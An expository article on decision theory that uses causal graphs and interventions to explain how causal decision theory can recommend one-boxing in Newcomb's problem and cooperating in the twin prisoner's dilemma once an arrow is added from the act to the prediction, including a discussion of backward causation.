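# Adding an arrow from the decision to the prediction: how causal decision theory can recommend one-boxing and cooperating with a copy

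## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and causal graphs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Most versions recommend the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They differ in which probability they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability the outcome would have if something set the act from outside, so that only the act's effects make a difference. The two theories agree on most choices because an act is usually evidence for the things it causes. Studying, for example, is both a sign that a student will pass an exam and a cause of passing it. Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are the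 standard cases in which an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box after forecasting one-boxing, and left it empty after forecasting two-boxing. The agent knows all this except the forecast. The agent's utility is linear in dollars.

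| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) that Nozick didn't specify the predictor's accuracy as a percentage, but said the agent has "enormous confidence" in the prediction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) states other conditions that most versions leave out. The predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The agent plays once and cares only about the money. The agent also has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction.

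The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has finished, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. In each column of the table, the figure in the bottom row is $1,000 more than the figure in the top row. An act that does better than another in every possible state "dominates" it, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has promised to signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or holds the million. The agent therefore knows the friend's advice without looking for the signal, and it would be strange to ignore it.

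The argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so gets a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both gets a thousand. On average, one-boxers get $990,000 and two-boxers get $11,000. An agent who wants money should want to be among the one-boxers, and it can join them just by taking one box.

Schmidtz and Wright trace the clash to two ways of drawing the table. If the possibilities are sorted by what the predictor foresaw, as above, two-boxing dominates. If they are sorted by whether the predictor is right or wrong, neither act dominates, because one-boxing pays far more when the predictor is right and two-boxing pays far more when the predictor is wrong. Both tables contain the same four outcomes, so we can't choose between them by arithmetic. The choice depends on whether the agent should count a state as depending on the act when the act is evidence for it, or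 only when the act influences it.

Nozick thought that a decision should depend on what the choice can influence. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, printed Nozick's example of a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should play baseball because choosing it would be evidence that he lacks the gene, since no choice of career can change who his father was. But Nozick allowed that whatever makes this case easy and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Most of the first 148 letters from the magazine's readers on Newcomb's problem had disagreed with him, with 89 favouring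 one box and 37 favouring both.

One-boxers also taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. David Lewis, a Princeton philosopher and two-boxer, took the taunt as the title of *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The million was never available to two-boxers, because the predictor had already decided to give it to people who would choose badly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers but didn't get rich by upgrading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* adds that causalists can concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor would do well to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even if the act of one-boxing is irrational.

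The reply explains why wealth is no proof of good sense, but it does less to explain why an agent who wants only money should follow a rule that foreseeably earns less of it. Lewis admitted that the reply need not persuade a one-boxer. He considered a mirror-image case, in which the predictor rewards whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, and showed that it is impossible. Once the predictor has credibly promised a large enough reward for a choice, making that choice is good news, so EDT recommends it. A follower of EDT can therefore never expect to gain by choosing irrationally, as EDT defines it. "So it's a standoff," Lewis wrote. Neal, who favours taking both boxes in every version that someone could build today, finds no consensus after 57 years.

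### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The second puzzle puts another player in the predictor's place. In a prisoner's dilemma two players, who can't communicate, each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the twin version the other player reasons exactly as you do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the likeness exact by giving both players the same source code. You know that the code will produce the same policy in both of you, but the only way to find out what that policy does is to decide. Your own payoffs are these:

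| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defection dominates, since it gets you 5 rather than 3 if your twin cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if your twin defects. Yet twins who both defect for this reason get 1 each, less than the 3 each would get if both cooperated. EDT recommends cooperating, because your cooperation is conclusive evidence that your twin cooperates too. CDT, as people usually apply it, recommends defecting, because your choice in one room doesn't affect your twin's choice in another.

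Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He relabelled the payoffs so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. This matches Newcomb's problem, except that there the million depends on a prediction. Lewis argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it, and that nobody has to form a belief about what the agent will do. On his account, the problem requires only a process whose result could warrant a prediction. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and watching what it does. Another prisoner in the same predicament is a replica to some degree, and an exact twin (a case Lewis credited to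 Nozick) is an extremely good one.

Even a poor replica can be reliable enough for EDT to favor one-boxing. Lewis calculated that the reliability of the predictive process must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, EDT favors cooperating if your partner matches your choice with a probability above 5/7, or about 71%. An exact twin exceeds both thresholds. Lewis would still defect, however alike the two players were, for the same reason he would take both boxes.

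### Causal graphs

Both puzzles depend on the difference between what an act indicates and what it causes, which causal graphs can describe precisely. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modeling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s and names two later works as especially influential, one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines and one by Judea Pearl.

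A household barometer illustrates the method. Low air pressure pulls the needle down and also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. The graph therefore has three nodes and two arrows, one from pressure to needle and one from pressure to storm. Pressure is a common cause of the other two variables, which makes them correlated even though neither affects the other.

The graph breaks one large probability into small ones. The joint probability of a complete set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents, which statisticians call a factorisation:

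P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ. For the barometer this gives:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

The arrows may not form a loop. Feedback between variables leads to difficulties, and *Graphical Causal Models* follows the usual practice of excluding it.

Suppose pressure is low on half of all days. The needle reads "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. Someone who looks at the barometer and sees "low" can be 90% sure that the pressure is low, so the probability of a storm is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. This is conditioning, in which the observer learns the value of a variable and updates beliefs about everything correlated with it.

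Someone else opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" with a finger. The needle's position is now evidence of nothing but the finger. Pressure is as likely to be low as before, and the probability of a storm is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, exactly what it was before anyone touched the barometer. This is an intervention, written do(needle = low). An intervention do(X = x) sets a variable from outside, deletes every arrow into it and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In the formula, the factor for that variable drops out:

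P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every i except j

This equation, called the truncated factorisation, holds for sets of values in which Xⱼ equals x, and all other sets get probability zero. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation with equations. An equation computes each variable from its parents and a random term, and an intervention replaces that equation with a constant. Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristic devices. Without equations or probabilities behind it, a diagram can convey an intuition but can't be used to prove a result.

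Correlations alone often can't show which way an arrow should point. For the pressure and the needle alone, P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) equals P(needle) × P(pressure | needle), so a graph with the arrow reversed fits the records equally well. The two graphs differ only in what they predict about interventions, such as pushing the needle. The reversed graph implies, absurdly, that pushing the needle can change the pressure. *Causal Inference* (2025), an introduction to the field, warns that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed for associations. Drawing an arrow makes such an assumption, which needs to be justified.

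### The two formulas

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the quarrel between EDT and CDT comes down to the difference between looking at the needle and pushing it. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), took up their proposal that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. Let a be an act, let s be the state that also affects the payoff (the prediction, or the twin's choice), and let U(a, s) be the utility of the two together. Then the expected utility of the act is:

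EDT: EU(a) = ∑ₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

CDT: EU(a) = ∑ₛ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

The formulas differ only in the "do". Philosophers had stated CDT in other ways before anyone wrote it like this. Lewis's version, from *Causal decision theory* (1981), averages over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts, and gives each hypothesis a weight that doesn't depend on which act is being evaluated. It recommends the same act in Newcomb's problem as the "do" formula.

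Applying the CDT formula requires a causal graph. In the graph MacDermott and colleagues draw for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition is a common cause of the act and the prediction, which both have arrows to the payoff. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction. The upper part of this graph has the same shape as the barometer graph, with the act in place of the needle and the prediction in place of the storm. Conditioning on one-boxing makes a prediction of one-boxing likely. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act and leaves the probability of each prediction unchanged, so the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher. In the twin dilemma, the shared source code is the common cause and no arrow joins the two players' acts, so CDT recommends defecting for the same reason.

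MacDermott and colleagues also describe how to measure the probabilities that CDT requires. An experimenter would find people similar to the agent, randomly assign each of them one box or two, and record what they receive. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. If a coin decided each assignment, the predictor would be right only half the time, whereas it foresees an ordinary agent's choice in Newcomb's problem 99 times in 100. A two-boxer can reply that the trial isolates the effect of the act itself, which is all that CDT is meant to measure. One-boxers who like CDT's formula have reason to reexamine the graph.

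Several authors have proposed keeping the CDT formula and changing the causal graph. They add an arrow from the agent's act to the prediction or to the twin's act, or a node with the same effect, and CDT then recommends one-boxing and cooperating.

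## The expected-utility calculation without and with the added arrow

The smallest causal graph of Newcomb's problem has three nodes. One arrow runs from the act to the money and another from the prediction to the money. Let p be the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Nothing in this graph connects the act to the prediction, so p stays the same whichever act the agent is considering, and CDT's formula gives:

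EU(one box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever p is. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, says that the predictor's remarkable success doesn't enter this calculation.

### Cutting the link

The fuller graph has the agent's predisposition behind both the act and the prediction. Write c for the predisposition, a for the act, s for the prediction and m for the money. The graph then factorises like this:

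P(c, a, s, m) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(s | c) × P(m | a, s)

An intervention on the act deletes the arrow from the predisposition, so the factor P(a | c) drops out. Summing over the predispositions shows what is left of the link between act and prediction:

P(s | do(a)) = ∑ P(c) × P(s | c) = P(s)

P(s | a) = ∑ P(c | a) × P(s | c)

The two lines differ only in how they weight the predispositions. An agent who conditions on the act updates their beliefs about their own predisposition, and therefore about what the predictor predicted, while an agent who intervenes on the act keeps their initial beliefs.

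Suppose that half of all agents are predisposed to one-box, that everyone acts as predisposed, and that the predictor reads the predisposition correctly 99% of the time. The probability of the million is 0.99 conditional on one-boxing and 0.01 conditional on two-boxing, so EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. Under an intervention on the decision, the probability is 0.5 either way, so CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

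The calculation is similar in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let x be the probability that your twin cooperates. With no link between the two acts, cooperating is worth 3x and defecting is worth 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defecting gains 1 + x, so the more likely you think your twin is to cooperate, the more you lose by cooperating, according to CDT. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, performs this surgery on an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the common cause might be that both players learned decision theory at college. CDT cuts the link and defects, whatever the common cause was.

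It would be a mistake to conclude that the surgery is always a bad idea. Altair also describes a parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, which (for the sake of the example) makes people adore cats and separately gives them nasty symptoms. Adoring cats is evidence of infection but doesn't cause it. Let b be the small benefit of adoring cats and B the large cost of the symptoms. EDT recommends adoring cats only if:

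b / B > P(symptoms | adore cats) − P(symptoms | don't)

CDT cuts the arrow from the parasite to the adoration, so adoring cats doesn't change the probability of symptoms, and CDT recommends it whatever these numbers are. That seems right, since giving up cats wouldn't cure anyone. Anyone who wants CDT to one-box would presumably like to keep this verdict. They can do so by changing the graph of Newcomb's problem, which changes neither the formula nor the graph of the parasite.

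### Adding the arrow

Take the common cause out and draw an arrow from the act to the prediction. The new factorisation is:

P(a, s, m) = P(a) × P(s | a) × P(m | a, s)

The act now has no parents, so an intervention has no arrow to delete. It removes the factor P(a), and P(s | a) survives. The probability of the prediction under an intervention is therefore the same as its probability conditional on the act, and at 99% accuracy CDT gives:

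EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The decision rule is the same one that recommended two-boxing without the added arrow. If the predictor has accuracy r for both one-boxers and two-boxers, the expected value of one-boxing is r × $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is better when 2r − 1 exceeds 0.001, so when r is above 0.5005. This is the threshold that Lewis found for EDT. The dominance argument no longer applies, because it compares the two acts within each column of the payoff table, and the act now influences which column the agent is in.

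In the twin case, suppose an arrow runs from your act to your twin's, and let k be the probability that the two acts match. Under CDT, cooperating is then worth 3k and defecting is worth k + 5(1 − k), or 5 − 4k, so cooperating has the higher expected utility when k exceeds 5/7. With an exact twin, k is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

Two-boxers accept this arithmetic but doubt that the graph with the arrow is adequate. Spohn remarks that if it were, one-boxing would be the only reasonable choice, and that nobody has ever doubted this.

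CDT's expected utilities now equal EDT's. The two theories assign the same values to the acts whenever P(s | do(a)) equals P(s | a) for every act and state. This happens if all of the correlation between act and state comes from the act's influence, with no common cause contributing, or if there is no correlation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that EDT also recommends taking both boxes if the million is equally probable given either act. But an author who adds the arrow and keeps the common cause can't simply use EDT's figures for CDT.

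### How strong the arrow must be

An arrow shows that one variable affects another, but not by how much. The strength of the arrow from act to prediction can be defined as:

strength = P(one-box predicted | do(one box)) − P(one-box predicted | do(both boxes))

Call the two probabilities on the right q₁ and q₂. One-boxing is worth q₁ × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Subtracting gives:

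EU(one box) − EU(both boxes) = strength × $1,000,000 − $1,000

So one-boxing has the higher expected utility if and only if the strength exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Altair's condition for adoring cats has the same form but uses probabilities conditional on the act instead of probabilities that follow from an intervention.

If the arrow accounts for the whole correlation and the predictor has equal accuracy r for both kinds of agent, the strength is 2r − 1, or 0.98 at 99% accuracy. Strength is a more general measure than accuracy. Suppose a predictor predicts one-boxing only 2% of the time when the agent one-boxes and 1% of the time when the agent two-boxes. If those figures hold under intervention, the strength is 0.01. One-boxing still has an expected payoff of $20,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing, even though 98% of one-boxers get nothing.

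In the twin dilemma, the better choice can depend on how likely your twin is to cooperate as well as on the arrow's strength, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. Let y be the probability that your twin cooperates if you are made to defect. Cooperating is then worth 3(y + strength) and defecting 1 + 4y, so cooperating is better when the strength exceeds (1 + y)/3. This never happens when the strength is below 1/3 and always happens when it is above 1/2. Between those values, it depends on y.

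An arrow can be weak even when the correlation is high. Suppose again that half of all agents have a predisposition to one-box, but only 99% of agents act as predisposed. The predictor reads the predisposition correctly 99% of the time. But in one game in 2,000, a cheating assistant waits to see what the agent does and then fills the box to match. This creates a real arrow from the act to the contents of the box (which stand in for the prediction here), with a strength of exactly 1/2,000, or 0.0005.

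| | Probability of the million if one-boxing | Probability of the million if two-boxing | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (conditioning) | 0.98021 | 0.01979 | $980,210 | $20,790 |
| CDT (intervening) | 0.50025 | 0.49975 | $500,250 | $500,750 |

The box matches the act in about 98% of games, so EDT recommends one-boxing by a huge margin, while CDT recommends two-boxing by $500. If the assistant cheated in one game in 500, the arrow's strength would be 0.002 and CDT would recommend one-boxing by $1,000, although the record of past games would look almost the same.

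A one-boxer therefore has to show that the arrow from act to prediction is strong enough, not just that it exists. The predictor's track record can't settle this, because it gives P(s | a), while the arrow's strength depends on P(s | do(a)), which depends on how the predictor works. But the threshold of 0.001 is very low, so a two-boxer who grants that there might be an arrow has to be confident that it is extremely weak.

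### Whether the standard graph contradicts the predictor's accuracy

One-boxers sometimes object that the causal decision theorist's graph represents a different problem, because the act and the prediction are unconnected in the graph even though the predictor in the story is almost infallible.

The complaint is fair if the three-node graph is meant to describe what agents do and what the predictor foresees. Causal graphs normally obey the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its effects once the values of its parents are fixed. In the three-node graph the act and the prediction have no parents and don't affect each other, so they must be independent. If half of all agents one-box, the predictor can be right only half the time, whatever the mix of forecasts. But Spohn notes that graphs of this kind are what Judea Pearl calls mutilated graphs.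 They show the situation after any arrows into the act have been removed, and a two-boxer who draws one has already assumed that the agent is intervening.

The same objection doesn't apply to the common-cause graph. If the predisposition fixes both the act and the prediction, the two always match without an arrow between them, so even perfect accuracy doesn't require the added arrow.

A better version of the complaint assumes that the predictor is perfect. In evaluating two-boxing, CDT still assigns probability p to the agent's taking both boxes and finding the million, an outcome worth $1,001,000 that the story seems to exclude. Whether this is a contradiction depends on which choices the predictor's accuracy covers. If it covers only the choices agents ordinarily make, there is no contradiction, because the calculation concerns an act set from outside, like the randomly assigned acts in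 the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe. But if the predictor would also have foreseen an act set from outside, then when the act is changed in this way, the prediction would change too. On the usual reading of causal graphs, that makes the act a cause of the prediction, so the arrow belongs in the graph. Most versions of the story expressly rule out any such influence, which is a problem for one-boxers.

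Stern's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, offers a way to one-box without the arrow. It considers a predictor who is right in every possible case, not just every case so far. If an outside cause could set the act, the prediction could be wrong. Since this predictor can't be wrong, there is no such cause, and an intervention on the act is impossible. Stern concludes that the agent should calculate by conditioning, as EDT does, and take one box.

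### Whether a choice is an intervention

Stern takes up a proposal by Glymour and Meek, who traced the dispute between CDT and EDT to a disagreement "about whether an action is an intervention" (quoted by Stern). They treated an intervention as a separate event, an extra cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes. Conditioning on that event sets the act but gives no information about the predisposition, and so none about the prediction. Everyone can therefore use the same rule of maximising ordinary conditional expected utility. An agent who expects the choice to be an intervention conditions on the intervention and takes both boxes, whereas an agent without that expectation conditions on the act and takes one.

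One-boxers can therefore argue in two ways. They can keep the standard graph and deny that the decision is an intervention, so the link between decision and prediction remains. Or they can accept that it is an intervention and add an arrow from the decision to the prediction, which the intervention does not remove. At 99% accuracy, both calculations can give $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but only the second follows CDT as defined here.

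Pearl holds that agents should always regard themselves as intervening when they make a genuine decision. Stern disagrees, even when the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs otherwise by pure chance, with no hidden cause, the agent again has nothing through which to intervene, and conditioning values one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $51,000. If the predictor instead errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, the errors have a cause, but the agent has no control over the air pressure, so deciding is still not a way of intervening.

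An agent may also be unsure whether its choice is an intervention. For this case, Stern first considers a hybrid rule that averages the two calculations, weighting CDT's by the agent's confidence that it is intervening. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, this rule recommends two-boxing only if that confidence exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%. This threshold is equivalent to the arrow's, because the two conditional probabilities of the million differ by 0.9, and 0.9 multiplied by a 1/900 chance of not intervening is 0.001. A small doubt about whether one is intervening therefore has the same effect on the choice as a weak arrow.

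Stern rejects the hybrid rule because there is more than one way to fail to intervene. In his example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, while a weird obsession with Halloween causes yellowish skin and ostracism at school. Moriah might reasonably wonder whether the obsession is causing her choice, but she knows that iron deficiency isn't. The hybrid rule still counts the correlations of yellowish skin with fatigue and with ostracism against the costume. Stern's replacement evaluates the intention to act, and each causal hypothesis specifies what that intention is correlated with. Only the correlation with ostracism then matters to Moriah.

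This replacement has a drawback that the added arrow avoids. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking might not cause the cancer. Most philosophers agree that if this were true, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. On Stern's theory, the correlation with cancer counts against smoking unless the smoker is certain that the intention is an intervention, and Stern accepts this result. Adding an arrow to the graph of Newcomb's problem doesn't change the advice to smokers.

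In the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to appeal to interventions at all. He first considers a case where the agent's predisposition fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs because of imperfect evidence about the agent. The act then has no independent cause, so there is no intervention to condition on. Yet the agent still has a choice to make, unless choosing requires a kind of free will that robots certainly lack, and many people study decision theory to program robots. Suppose instead that the act does have an independent cause, such as random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. Those fluctuations are technically interventions, but they aren't something the agent does, and it would be odd to choose by asking what would be likely if one's muscles twitched.

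Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, is that conditioning on an intervention can bring back the kind of correlation that CDT should ignore. For example, an agent might be equally confident in two hypotheses. On the first, an intervention and a good outcome each have probability 0.9, and on the second each has probability 0.1. The intervention and the outcome are independent on both hypotheses. But learning that the intervention has occurred raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent who intervened because of this increase would be acting on a spurious correlation.

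To avoid this, Schwarz goes back to averaging over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts, as Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms did. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the box contains the million and another is that it is empty. Two-boxing is $1,000 better under both, so it has the higher expected utility without any surgery.

These objections seriously weaken the idea that CDT is just EDT applied to interventions. They weaken the case for the added arrow less, because the arrow has a counterpart in the theory that Schwarz prefers. The counterpart is a third hypothesis, on which the box would contain the million if the agent took one box and would be empty if the agent took both. On this hypothesis, one-boxing is $999,000 better. If the agent gives it a probability of h, one-boxing has the higher expected utility overall when h exceeds 0.001. Someone who dislikes the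 "do" notation therefore still has to decide how probable this hypothesis is.

### Knowing one's own decision

The philosopher Ellery Eells instead tried to reconcile the two theories by arguing that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes. Huttegger introduces the idea with an imaginary tickle. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no further evidence about the million, so the tickle "screens off" the act from the state.

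Real agents have no such tickle, but Eells thought that they have something as good. A common cause can lead a rational agent to one-box only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make one-boxing look best. Agents who know their own beliefs and desires therefore already know whatever the act could have revealed. In graphical terms, the common cause has an arrow to the prediction and another to the decision node, and only the decision node has an arrow to the act. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* gives the condition in Eells's notation, where CC is the common cause, A the act and R a description of the agent's beliefs and desires:

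Pr(CC | A & R) = Pr(CC | not-A & R)

If this holds, each prediction has the same probability whichever act the agent considers, so two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher under EDT, as it does under CDT. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without assuming that a common cause always screens off its effects from each other.

An agent who knows the decision and always carries it out gives the other act a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on that act are undefined. The agent must therefore allow some chance of failing to carry out the decision, and such a failure must not be evidence about the state. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, discusses a case where it would be evidence. In this prisoner's dilemma, suggested by Bas van Fraassen, whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably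 affect the other in the same way, so even a prisoner who knows their own decision learns something about the other prisoner from their own act. Sobel finds the case far-fetched, though possible.

Huttegger sets out a more basic problem, first raised by Skyrms. Deliberation takes time, and agents learn what they will decide only by deliberating. Suppose an agent who follows EDT starts out undecided. At this stage the act is strong evidence about the prediction, so one-boxing looks better and the agent leans towards it. As the agent grows surer of one-boxing, the act becomes less informative. When the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by exactly 0.001, the acts are equally good, and deliberation stalls with the agent nearly but not fully resolved to take one box. Huttegger fixes this by letting the difference keep shrinking for as long as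 deliberation lasts, however sure the agent is. It then falls below 0.001, and the agent switches to two-boxing. On this model, EDT and CDT conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their choices.

Even successful screening off doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT. Sobel imagines a filmgoer who is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out. The filmgoer also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message when and only when there is popcorn, and that only this message would make them go to the lobby. Going is excellent evidence of popcorn, so EDT favours it. The more the filmgoer expects to go, the more they expect to find popcorn, and by the time the act has stopped being informative, they are almost certain the popcorn is there. Sobel thinks they should have stayed in their seat. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better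 whatever the agent comes to believe about the box.

Eells's argument also works only if no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. Knowing one's decision blocks the path through the common cause, but it can't block a direct arrow. If that arrow were strong enough, EDT and CDT would both recommend taking one box. Spohn accepts Eells's case for two-boxing on Eells's graph, but proposes a different graph in which the decision causes the prediction.

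## The arrow read as backward causation

Taken at face value, the added arrow from the act to the prediction means that the agent's choice causes a prediction made earlier. On this reading, one-boxing is uncontroversial. If the predictor can look into the future, watch the agent choose and fill the box to match, then taking one box causes the million to be there. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) note in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* that CDT and EDT then both recommend one-boxing, but for different reasons. CDT recommends it because of the causal link, which EDT does not need.

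Bourne and Caddick Bourne think a causalist can still reasonably try to take both boxes in one of their cases, where the predictor receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the agent took. They argue that the extra £1,000 is worth having whatever the opaque box contains, even though an agent who decides to take both could get the million only by a fluke, such as a last-minute accident that leaves them holding one box. But this reasoning holds the contents fixed while the act varies, which the accurate record rules out. If the accident has probability f, deciding on both boxes is worth f × £1,000,000 + (1 − f) × £1,000, while deciding on one is worth £1,000,000. CDT therefore recommends one box unless the accident is certain.

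Most authors exclude backward causation from the start. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote James Joyce, a defender of CDT, whose definition of a Newcomb problem includes the agent's belief that the choice won't affect the prediction. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) reports an argument that a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine, since future events would determine present predictions. It replies that Nozick meant to exclude backward causation and required only high accuracy. But backward causation has to be ruled out separately, because lowering the accuracy doesn't rule it out. A signal from the future that was right 99% of the time would still be backward causation, and easily strong enough for CDT to favour one-boxing.

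In 1970 Newcomb co-wrote a paper on the "antitelephone", a device for sending messages to the past using tachyons, which are hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* explains that such messages seemed possible because some observers would see tachyons travelling backwards in time. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, Newcomb thought the device was impossible because it would allow a contradiction.

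### Schmidt's dwarfs

The philosopher J. L. Mackie concluded in 1977 that Newcomb's game "simply cannot occur". In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, Schmidt (1998) tried to show that it could, without tachyons or time loops. His story takes place in a deterministic universe that obeys classical physics. A civilisation of dwarfs, too small for any human instrument to detect, can measure the particles in a human body and compute what the person will do over the next 24 hours.

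The dwarfs leave two boxes on a player's kitchen table. One holds a £1,000 cheque, and the other holds a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. They wrote the tiny cheque a day earlier, and made it out for the million only if they foresaw that the player would leave the £1,000. Thousands of people play. Everyone who leaves the £1,000 gets the million, and everyone who takes it gets only that.

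Schmidt argues that the players would naturally think their choice influenced the cheque, though he doesn't suppose that any signal travels into the past. He treats causation as a practical concept that people use to understand how the events in their lives are related. He compares the players to the chief in a story by the philosopher Michael Dummett. The chief dances to make the young men of the tribe brave on a lion hunt. They travel for two days, hunt for two and travel home for two, and he dances for all six. If the men have always been brave when he danced and never when he didn't, and he feels free to dance or not, he will feel that their courage is partly up to him even after the hunt. Schmidt allows that in other senses of "cause" there is no backward causation in his scenario.

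In a darker version, a tiny robot kills an innocent dwarf if it predicts that the player will take the £1,000. Ćirković and Cvetićanin quote Schmidt's two descriptions of the crime in *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*. In the mechanical description, the arrangement of particles shortly before the prediction caused the robot to predict the choice. In the human description, the player took the money out of greed, and "as a result" the robot predicted it. A court in the story prefers the human description and convicts the player of complicity in murder.

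Ćirković and Cvetićanin doubt that the dwarfs could make the prediction. Planets are easy to predict because they are few and far from other stars, whereas a person constantly interacts with beds, dinners and other people. In Newtonian physics, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the dwarfs would have to observe the whole universe. If influences travel no faster than light, the dwarfs need to observe only the region within 24 light-hours, but data from its edge would take the full 24 hours to arrive. Ćirković and Cvetićanin also imagine that the dwarfs predict the jury's verdict and seal it in an envelope. If the jury then convicted, it would confirm the mechanical description, according to which the player had no real alternative.

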